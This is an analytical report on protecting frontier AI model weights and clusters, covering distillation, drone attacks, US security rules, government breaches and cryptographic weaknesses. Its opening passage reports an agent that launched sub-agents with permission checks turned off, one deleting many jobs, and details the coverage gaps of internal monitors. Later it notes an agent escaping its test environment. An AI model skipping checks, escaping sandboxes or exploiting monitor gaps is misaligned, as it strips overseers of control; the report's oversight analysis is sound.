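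The case closest to sabotage happened on an Anthropic cluster that held very sensitive resources. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because its monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents. People noticed because the jobs were gone, but they might not have noticed if an agent had slightly altered the jobs' results instead.

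Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their checks. Its monitoring still has gaps, which vary with the kind of traffic:

- One monitor reads every output that includes extended reasoning from the most common agent software.
- A second, which also sees the instructions given to the model, reads a quarter of the potentially harmful actions taken through the most common coding tools.
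- For other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, this second monitor reads 0.2%.

If the monitor picked requests at random from traffic of the last kind, it would have an 18% chance of reading at least one request from a 100-request attack, and an 86% chance for a 1,000-request attack. It would then have to recognise the request as part of an attack. A later filter removes most false alarms but, in two of Anthropic's tests, also removed most of the real problems, according to thezvi. People then review about 50 cases a week.

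With more computing power, a company could read more of its traffic. This is one of the few defences that a company with millions of chips can run more easily than a small public laboratory, although the company also has far more traffic to read.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker can get much of a model's value without entering the cluster. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

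Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) described misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. The company accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic can see patterns in its customers' accounts that outsiders cannot, but it competes with both companies, so its accusation is not neutral evidence.

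The copier needs a reasonably good model of its own, chips to train it on, and enough of the target model's answers to learn from. It does not get the target model's weights. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes another model clearly better at coding, hacking or biology.

Ten thousand transcripts of 50 pages each would fill only about 1.5 gigabytes and pass through a limit of 10 megabits per second in 20 minutes. They would equal 0.05% of one day's output from a service with 100 million users who each received ten pages. An outbound limit low enough to stop them would also stop the company from serving its customers. Shielded rooms, guards and encrypted chips would not help, because whoever is collecting the transcripts uses the service as a customer does.

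Companies try to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. The reasoning a model writes before it answers is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy it, so Anthropic shows customers only a summary. For Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, Anthropic also uses a smaller model to rewrite the notes produced between steps of a task, turning passages of 50 to 500 tokens into shorter paraphrases.

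Anthropic tested these defences by training models on the resulting transcripts. The transcripts became clearly less useful for learning coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. The company said the defences were "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them, according to ai.rud.is. The defences also show honest customers less of how the model reached its answer.

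Checking who the customers are may do more to stop a state from copying a model through its answers. A government could help because its intelligence agencies are better able than a sales department to identify front companies. A national programme that gives access only to vetted scientists also has an advantage over a company that sells to the public. But if these measures work, states will have more reason to steal the weights, as Anthropic expects.

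### Attacks on buildings

Companies must rely on the state where their data centres stand for protection against military attack. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A company can reinforce its buildings, keep spare equipment and put its sites far apart, but it cannot run an air defence system, and in the United States a private owner generally may not shoot down a drone.

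The attacks on those sites show that a state will hit a large American company's data centres during a conflict. They are not evidence that Iran was trying to stop AI development, because the sites were ordinary cloud data centres that served banks and other businesses.

Owning many sites helps a company survive such an attack. If an attacker destroys one site, an owner with thirty equal sites loses about 3% of its capacity, while a government with three loses a third. This advantage of greater computing power applies mainly to serving customers, because a training run that needs 100,000 closely connected chips cannot simply move to thirty smaller buildings.

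An owner can keep a recent checkpoint elsewhere so that an attack that destroys the machines doesn't also destroy months of training, but the second copy gives thieves another target. Losing a cluster of 100,000 chips for six months would still cost about $870 million in computing time, at $2 per chip per hour.

The former special forces soldiers who toured a data centre with Harris and Harris expected a $30,000 attack to cause at least as long a delay. The owner could prevent that attack cheaply and without help, but an owner in a war zone needs the state's help to stop drones.

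### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

AI companies have begun to recruit the expertise they lack. OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring people from US intelligence to defend against foreign spies, and OpenAI is reportedly recruiting from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, told the press that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider benefits if companies believe this, but few experts would dispute it after the cases above.

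These recruits know how foreign services approach employees, and they can help a company notice inconsistencies in a job applicant's story. This should strengthen defences against insiders, the weakest part of Anthropic's stated protection. But former officers lose access to current classified reports when they leave, and companies have no authority to disrupt a foreign spy's operation. For this reason, Rosen has asked the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

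Companies' recruitment of security experts also affects national programmes, which need the same people. A company can pay an experienced counterintelligence officer far more than a government salary, so when a state wants to run a highly secure cluster, some of the best candidates may already work for the companies it hopes to outdo.

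## The security rules of national AI programmes

A government that cannot match companies' salaries for security experts can still write rules, and the US government has written many since November 2025. Most require good practice in general terms. The rule that most clearly identifies the attacker is a section of the December 2025 defence act on theft and sabotage by foreign states, but it doesn't require anything of companies.

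RAND's security levels are useful for judging such rules because each level is defined by the attackers it is meant to stop, such as criminal groups and industrial spies at SL3 or a state's top-priority operation at SL5. If rules only require a list of good practices, an owner can follow them all and still have the model weights stolen.

### What the Genesis order requires

The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which established the Genesis Mission, requires the Secretary of Energy to run the mission's shared computing platform in a way that meets "security requirements consistent with its national security and competitiveness mission". These include existing federal rules on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. The clause binds the Department of Energy but adds no new standard and does not specify which attackers the platform must be protected against.

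The order counts its deadlines from 24 November 2025:

| Deadline | Task | Security content |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | List at least 20 scientific and technical challenges | None |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify available computers, storage and networks, including those of industry partners | None |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to bring in outside datasets | The plan must include "risk-based" cybersecurity measures |
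| 240 days (22 July) | Review robotic laboratories and production sites | None |
| 270 days (21 August) | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | None |
| One year (24 November), then yearly | Report to the President | None of the six required topics is security |
| No deadline | Set cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators, and procedures for vetting users | The whole task |

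The Secretary could therefore demonstrate a working platform on time without finishing the rules on who may use it. Officials under pressure tend to do tasks with deadlines first. Other agencies that contribute data or machines have even more freedom, because under the order they are only "encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures.

The order also provides no money, so everything in it depends on funding from Congress. A 2025 tax and spending law had already given the department $150 million, available through 2026, to build AI models with industry. In early 2026 the department invited research teams to apply for $293 million in Genesis grants, and one of the 21 topics was cybersecurity for scientific work that uses AI. An even split would give that topic about $14 million, though the department need not divide the money evenly. Research grants also do not pay for guards or shielded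 rooms.

### What the Department of Energy has published since

In March 2026, around the 120-day deadline, a group of experts from across the Department of Energy was still devising the cybersecurity and user vetting plan, according to the department's slide deck *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*. The slides also describe the American Science Cloud, which will connect the mission's machines, data and models. It has 17 initial infrastructure partners, nearly all of them national laboratories or their facilities, and will also use commercial cloud companies.

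The cloud's security functions include checking users' identities, controlling access and "risk ownership". Risk ownership presumably means deciding who is responsible if something goes wrong, but the slides do not assign that responsibility to anyone.

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, adds that the platform will have to work in open, restricted and classified environments and protect data and models at each level. It will connect cloud computers with the department's supercomputers and with laboratories and production sites, including those of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

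One planned feature would make it harder to protect the model weights by limiting outbound data. The platform is eventually meant to serve trillions of tokens per minute to the department's scientists. A trillion tokens is about 4 terabytes of text, roughly the size of the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model. If even a small share of that text had to leave the protected area, the limit would have to be set too high to delay a thief for long. The department would therefore have to keep most of the answers, and the scientists reading them, inside that area.

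The platform should also run hundreds of AI agents at once on long scientific tasks, with some agents connected to experimental equipment. Vetting the scientists who start these agents would do little to stop an agent that misbehaves, as several did at AI companies in 2026. The plan would need separate rules for what agents may access.

The lack of published detail is only weak evidence that the platform is insecure. The department has run classified computers for decades and has good reason not to describe their defences. But it cannot keep all of its rules secret from the hundreds of companies and universities in the Genesis consortium, because they need to know which ones to follow. A published standard would help them even if it left out the most sensitive measures.

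### AI companies inside the national laboratories

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, examines AI companies' work inside US national laboratories. Wentz argues that both sides gain. The laboratories have decades of scientific data that companies cannot get elsewhere, and their supercomputers can create more by simulating nuclear reactions or the ageing of materials. In return, the laboratories get models that could find problems in the nuclear stockpile or detect intruders in their networks.

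The main drawback of sharing data outside the laboratories is that more organisations hold something worth stealing. Classified weapons systems are on networks with no outside connection, but much of the related research is not. A spy who finds a laboratory too hard to break into can try a university or cloud provider that holds the same data. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen API keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets.

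Wentz also argues that if a foreign state breaks into a company's systems at a nuclear weapons laboratory, American officials may not be able to tell whether it wanted the company's model or nuclear secrets. They might therefore respond much more harshly than they would to ordinary commercial espionage. This might deter some states, but if one tried anyway, a theft of commercial secrets could turn into a nuclear crisis.

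The deterrent is probably weaker than the danger. It works only if the attacker expects the United States to notice the theft and identify the thief, and the people running a top-priority operation work hard to prevent both. Wentz gives no example of an intrusion that escalated in this way, so the danger is only a plausible inference.

Wentz wants Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about attacks. In February 2026, Congress renewed the act only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wentz also wants the government to classify leading AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help. For the American Science Cloud, he recommends strict approval of members, identity checks, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

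### Defence contractors

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon face a more demanding law, the defence act for fiscal year 2026. It was enacted on 18 December 2025 and has two sections on securing the AI that the Pentagon uses.

Section 1512 binds the Pentagon itself, and required it to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days (by 16 June 2026), according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws. The Pentagon also had to review its own practices and report the gaps to Congress by 31 August. The section does not require it to publish either document, so the public may never learn how large the gaps were.

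The policy has to cover seven kinds of attack, including tampering with models, using their answers to copy them, and attacking suppliers. This is more specific than the Genesis order, but it still doesn't specify the attacker's skill. Defences that stop a password thief from tampering with a model may not even slow down a foreign intelligence service.

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then change its procurement rules so that the companies that develop, host or store that AI have to follow it. The framework covers weights, source code, training data and development methods, as well as insider risk. Requirements must be stricter where theft or tampering would do more harm. The most capable systems must have protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for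 intelligence, weapons and military command.

This is the closest any binding American rule comes to SL5. It would probably still fall short, because the SL5 draft also requires weight enclaves, self-protecting accelerators and many other measures.

The section also has an ambiguity that may be a large loophole. It covers systems "acquired by" the Pentagon and their components. If a company sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public, a broad reading would protect the weights wherever the company keeps them, since they are a component of something the Pentagon acquired. But the law may protect only the Pentagon's copy, in which case a thief could steal identical weights from the company's commercial cluster. The Pentagon must tailor its requirements narrowly where practicable, which favours this narrower reading. On either reading, the law does not cover a powerful model that the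 Pentagon never acquires, such as one a company keeps for its own research.

The framework has no deadline, but a progress report to Congress is due after 180 days. The Pentagon is to build the framework into its existing certification scheme for contractors, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. The Pentagon created that scheme because self-assessment had failed, so it may be stricter than the laws Congress passes for other industries. But section 1513 creates duties only for the Pentagon until it changes its procurement rules.

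The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. This is reasonable in principle, but without good public figures for that harm, officials will have to rely largely on estimates from contractors, who have an interest in overstating it.

### Guidance from the National Security Agency

Members of Congress also tried to make the NSA write security guidance for AI companies, including those that do not sell to the Pentagon. A House bill of June 2025 called for an "AI Security Playbook" (AGORA, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025). Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young introduced a Senate version that November, which would also have required contingency plans (Office of Sen. Kelly, *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). Neither bill had become law when AGORA last collected the texts in early 2026.

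Congress did put much of their content into section 6601 of the same defence act, though, so that is the provision to watch. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to find weaknesses in advanced AI that foreign states could exploit for "theft or sabotage", and to identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a foreign state most if it gained access to them.

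The section covers the right attacker and, unlike RAND's levels, includes sabotage. It also lets the NSA publish a classified version, which could describe real methods of attack that no public standard can mention. Companies whose staff have no clearances could not read that version, so the guidance would work best if the government also helped vet their staff.

Section 6601 requires the NSA to write the guidance but sets no deadline. Its weakness is that it does not require companies or agencies to act on the guidance. It also omits the progress reports to Congress that both of the earlier bills would have required.

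### The directives of June 2026

President Trump signed two directives on AI security in the first week of June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes them as a more cautious approach after a period in which companies had a relatively free hand.

The national security memorandum of 5 June tells agencies to help willing companies protect their models and data centres. The deadlines for a plan covering high-security computing facilities (3 September) and for the partnerships with companies (3 October) have passed. The help is meant to resemble what the government already gives defence contractors, and it includes stopping rivals from using a model's answers to copy it. It could also include joint research that companies cannot do alone, perhaps on open problems such as detecting poisoned training data.

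The memorandum is mandatory for agencies. Defence and intelligence officials also had until October to submit a strategy with baseline AI security practices for agencies that do national security work. A classified annex was due in September and could name particular attackers, so the public text does not cover everything agencies must do.

The memorandum also treats AI companies as a possible threat. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or foreign adversary can disable or seriously alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The approval requirement would make it harder for a rogue employee at a supplier to sabotage a system with an update, but it could also delay urgent security fixes while officials decide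 whether to approve them.

Three days earlier, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) had set up a voluntary arrangement for testing new models. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence.

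The tests measure how dangerous a model would be in an attacker's hands, not how well its developer protects it. Most of the arrangement's security terms cover the government's use of the model, including protection against insiders. These terms are sensible, because someone could also steal an unreleased model through officials who have access to it. But a developer could take part fully and still protect its weights only to SL2.

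It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the government had still not published the framework. If a company believes it needs informal approval to release a model, officials could in principle ask for better security in return. Outsiders could not read such a requirement, so researchers could not compare it with SL3 or SL5.

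The same order could help small programmes more directly. It directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Public clusters could use those fixes too.

### Bills in Congress

The House proposal for an audit of weight security appeared in June 2026 in the draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine the measures that protect model weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire independent auditors to check their risk plans. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries.

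An audit could resolve some of the uncertainty about companies' security, though it would not itself protect any weights. An auditor with legal access could see the internal systems that Anthropic said outside reviewers had not seen. The private audits would be less informative if they mainly checked whether companies followed their own plans, since Anthropic's plan excludes most state attackers from its scope. Under the draft, auditors would also judge whether a plan is adequate, so how informative the audits were would depend largely on the standard CAISI gave them.

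In July some of the same lawmakers introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists independent audits and incident reports among the bill's duties, but not the government audit of weight security. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

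Other bills would mostly add reporting or voluntary measures. In October, senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is more likely to pass, because Congress passes one every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. An earlier House version included a programme for reporting and fixing AI security incidents at the Pentagon.

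| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Attacker it names |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis order | Binding on the Energy Department | None |
| Section 1512 | Binding on the Pentagon | None, only kinds of attack |
| Section 1513 | Binding on the Pentagon, and on its contractors once procurement rules change | Those most interested in highly capable AI, with no level of skill given |
| Section 6601 | The NSA must write guidance, which companies may ignore | Foreign states |
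| June memorandum | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Foreign adversaries and AI suppliers, with no level of skill given |
| Order on frontier models | Voluntary for developers | None for the protection of weights |
| Audit of weight security | Only proposed | None |

### Britain, the European Union, China and India

Public AI clusters in other countries come under general cybersecurity rules as well as their own terms of access. Britain's main document on the subject, the government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, is voluntary. Its 13 principles include assessing threats, securing suppliers and monitoring systems, and each organisation decides which attackers to prepare for.

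The European Union goes further, at least for commercial models. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to protect both the models and the infrastructure that holds them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that follow it must state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, which roughly matches the SL3 attacker. However, the act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and many users of public clusters build such models.

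China's general standard for network security is similar to RAND's approach. It grades systems by the harm that a failure would cause, and describes the attacker that each grade should withstand. The third grade should resist organised outside groups with considerable resources, and the fourth should resist hostile organisations at the level of a state. The standard predates today's AI clusters, so it has no equivalent of a weight enclave. A system with the fourth grade would also not necessarily stop a state attacker.

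India's rules concentrate on what happens after an attack. Since 2022, data centres and cloud providers have had to report many kinds of incident to the national computer emergency team within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. Because private cloud providers supply most of the IndiaAI Mission's chips, these rules matter more to the Mission than they would to a programme that owned its machines. Reporting should help the government notice a pattern of attacks, but it comes too late to protect model weights that have already been stolen.

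### Fixed requirements or flexible ones

Supporters of flexible standards have a reasonable case. The executive order on frontier models credits America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden companies with regulation. Attacks also change quickly, and a detailed rule can become obsolete before officials revise it. A House committee's draft bill would have CAISI improve AI security through voluntary agreements (House Science Committee, 2026). It lists the same seven kinds of attack as section 1512. The two sides could change such agreements as soon as they learned of a new threat.

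A rule could set a fixed goal by naming the attacker a cluster must withstand, and let each owner choose the defences. For SL3, the government could test the result by hiring ten experienced professionals for several months with a budget of $1 million, which is affordable for a cluster that costs billions. The government would need to repeat the test. If such a team had a one-in-five chance of success each time, the cluster would pass one test 80% of the time but four in a row only 41% of the time.

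This approach works less well for SL5. No government will spend $1 billion and years of work on a realistic test of one cluster, so inspectors would have to check for particular measures instead. That brings back the problem of rules that go out of date.

RAND and Nevo recommend a secure pilot site that only runs finished models. Building one would avoid part of this dispute because it imposes nothing on companies. The government could measure the site's cost and the delays it caused users, which would give the Pentagon better figures for the comparison that section 1513 requires. Those figures would be less useful for judging the cost of securing training.

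The June memorandum comes close to such a proposal, since its computing plan should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work. Both depend on funding from Congress, and the memorandum does not specify which attackers the facilities should withstand.

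## How well governments protect their own systems

The case for government protection assumes that governments can protect their own systems. Their record is easier to check than a company's, because public bodies report serious breaches to legislators and face published audits. This also makes government failures more visible, so a long list of them doesn't prove that companies do better.

### Four break-ins

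| Target | Way in | Duration | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Personnel Management | Login details stolen from a contractor | May 2014 to April 2015 | Records on about 22 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints |
| US Department of Energy | A tampered update to SolarWinds software, which manages networks | Spring to December 2020 | None made public; the department said the malware reached only business networks |
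| Academic supercomputers in several European countries | Researchers' stolen login details | Unclear; operators noticed in May 2020 | Computing time and days of lost service |
| US nuclear weapons agency | A zero-day flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software | From 18 July 2025; public within days | A "very small number" of systems affected, with no known loss of classified information |

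The US Office of Personnel Management watched one group of hackers in its network for two months and expelled them in late May 2014. A second group had got in about three weeks earlier and stayed for almost a year. In November 2014 the agency's inspector general recommended that it consider shutting down systems without a valid security approval, but by then the second group had copied the security clearance files.

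Russian hackers reached the Energy Department through a tampered update from a supplier it trusted. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the hackers broke further into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. FireEye, a private security company, uncovered the operation after finding the hackers in its own network. The episode is fairly good evidence that governments don't defend ordinary networks much better than companies do, but poor evidence that they defend them worse.

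The European case is the closest to an attack on a public AI cluster. The hackers logged in with researchers' accounts, some from universities in Canada, China and Poland, and at some centres they appear to have used a flaw in Linux to gain administrator access. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, which helped the hackers move from one to the next. ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, closed for well over a week, and all its users needed new login details. At some sites the hackers only wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but a spy with the same access could have copied any model weights on the machine.

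The SharePoint attack did less damage, partly because of Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had written the flawed software, but the flaw affected only copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers. The Energy Department said it was little affected because it mostly used the cloud version.

Break-ins at government agencies continue. In November 2026, hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It gave the agencies access to open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources, according to *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026). *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person who said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

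### What auditors find

Audits are better evidence of governments' ordinary defences than a few famous breaches. By May 2024, US agencies had not carried out 567 (35%) of the 1,610 public cybersecurity recommendations that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had made since 2010.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found security gaps at the Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission. In 2022 the GAO reported that the department's nuclear weapons agency and its contractors had not fully adopted basic practices for managing cyber risk. Three of the seven contractors that ran the agency's sites did not think they had to monitor their subcontractors' cybersecurity. In 2023 the GAO reported that the department's programme against insider threats still lacked seven required measures more than eight years after it began. By then, independent reviewers had given the department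 nearly 50 findings and recommendations.

The report on insiders matters more for AI because Anthropic says it cannot reliably stop theft by insiders with lasting access. A national AI programme run by the department might have the same weakness. But auditors check whether an organisation follows required practices, and a missing practice doesn't mean anyone has stolen anything. Nobody publishes comparable audits of AI companies, which could have just as many gaps.

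### Classified networks and open machines

Three of the four break-ins in the table involved unclassified systems, and the Energy Department said its business networks breached in the SolarWinds attack were also unclassified. Supporters of government protection can fairly reply that states keep their most important secrets on separate, isolated networks. These networks have a better public record against hackers, but they have also been breached. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread from a USB drive to classified US military networks, and removing it reportedly took about 14 months.

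Insiders have done more damage. In 2016 a CIA software engineer, Joshua Schulte, copied the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. A CIA task force estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It found that staff had shared administrator passwords and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also concluded that the CIA might still not have known about the loss if a foreign state had received the tools and kept quiet.

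That theft closely resembles the theft of a model. A two-trillion-parameter model fills about 4 terabytes, well within the upper estimate of what Schulte took. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, kept about 50 terabytes of data at home, according to prosecutors, after taking material from government employers for up to 20 years. Not all of it was secret, and there is no public evidence that he passed it to anyone, but twelve copies of such a model would fit in 50 terabytes.

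A limit on outbound network traffic would not have stopped either man, because both physically carried the data out. The SL5 draft's two-person rule and its ban on personal devices would have made this much harder. The CIA and the NSA could have imposed such rules years earlier and had good reason to, which suggests that knowing how to protect secrets is easier than getting busy staff to accept the inconvenience.

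National AI programmes use both classified and unclassified networks, and much of their computing power is on the unclassified ones, which are less protected. The Genesis machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne mainly serve open science, as does Isambard-AI in Britain. Los Alamos, by contrast, planned to move Venado, which holds an OpenAI model, to a classified network. A government's promise to protect AI as well as it protects nuclear secrets therefore covers only part of its programme, unless it also closes the open machines to most of the scientists they were built for.

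### What Mythos found in classified systems

The most direct evidence of how well government systems withstand private AI comes from 2026 tests of Anthropic's Mythos model. Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

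An unnamed US official later made a weaker claim to the Associated Press: Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests through Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could secure important software. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

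The two accounts describe very different results, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it and get past any other defences. Warner's version has spread more widely. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* repeats that Mythos was reportedly able to breach the government's most sensitive systems within hours. The official's account is probably more reliable, since it is more specific and Warner was passing on what someone else had said, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

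There is no public record of the test conditions, including how many systems the agencies tested, whether Mythos had their source code or a user's account, and whether defenders were trying to stop it. Classified networks have no outside connection, so somebody must have brought the model inside or given it a copy of the software to examine. The tests therefore probably measured what an attacker could do after getting into a network, rather than how hard it is to get in.

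An isolated network still depends partly on the defences inside it. RAND scored a top-priority state operation at 4 out of 5 for breaking digitally into such a network, which means a chance of success of roughly 60–80%. If the inner defences then stopped half of the intruders, the overall chance would be 30–40%. If a model like Mythos could defeat those defences every time, the overall chance would double to 60–80%, even though the network was still just as isolated.

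More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift its June restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. But if other models, including some that anyone can download, are nearly as good, more attackers can already do what Mythos did.

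The tests are strong evidence that a company's AI can find weaknesses that government security teams had missed. They are much weaker evidence that companies protect their own systems better, because nobody has published the results of the same test on an AI company's network. Weeks later, OpenAI's agent escaped from the company's own test environment.

### New weaknesses in cryptography

Discoveries announced in December 2026 bear directly on the claim that governments have knowledge companies lack, because governments have long had an advantage in codebreaking. On 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office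 also said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics but did not affect the new post-quantum standards. Some press reports had gone further, describing software that could break encryption used by banks.

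These findings concern a secret weakness of unknown size in the older encryption methods. They are separate from a result published the same week about the methods meant to replace them. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Anthropic said the result made it "somewhat less confident" in the standards over the long run, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

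Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the available hints:

- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said it had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods in use today, are affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
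- The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word for attacks that may be far from practical.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

Only Prince claimed to have been briefed, and the briefing only advised him on what to assume. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that, before the companies' statement, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is still consistent with what the companies have said, since a weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack needs and still leave far too much to carry out.

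Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew the encryption was weak, and either answer makes government protection harder to argue for. If the NSA did not know, two companies overtook it in its own speciality. If it did, it left American companies and agencies using weak encryption, perhaps so that it could read other countries' messages.

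An agency that attacks foreign computers has a reason to keep some of the flaws it finds secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before somebody stole EternalBlue, its software for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, the thieves published the software in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An AI company that relies on such an agency for warnings should expect to hear about only some of the flaws the agency finds.

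Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had also shut down AI companies' research on cryptography and wanted future work to require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at findings. These restrictions would make leaks less likely, but they would also slow down the people finding the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the restrictions would not stop rivals from making the same discoveries.

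### Encrypted links between secure sites

When two sites open an encrypted link, their devices first prove who they are with digital signatures and agree on a secret key. Both steps normally use public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic curves. The devices then encrypt the data with that key, using a different kind of cipher such as AES. The NSA's advice mainly concerns the public-key steps. An attacker who can break the key agreement gets the secret key and doesn't need to attack AES. An attacker who can forge signatures could impersonate the receiving site and receive a checkpoint meant for it.

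An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Suppose an owner will replace the weak encryption method in *m* years, the data must stay secret for *s* years after it is sent, and attackers will be able to break the method in *t* years. If *m* + *s* is greater than *t*, attackers will be able to read some of the recorded data while it still needs to be secret.

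Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace the cryptography in their systems by the middle of 2027, about half a year from now. If a model's weights lose most of their value in two years, the companies are safe from later decryption as long as attackers can't break the current encryption within two and a half years. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies have until 2030 to replace the key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the signatures and until 2035 for everything else. If a system switched at the end of 2030 and carried weapons data that had to stay secret for 30 years, the current encryption would have to hold for 34 years. Slow migration is therefore a bigger problem for a national laboratory's scientific data than for a company's models.

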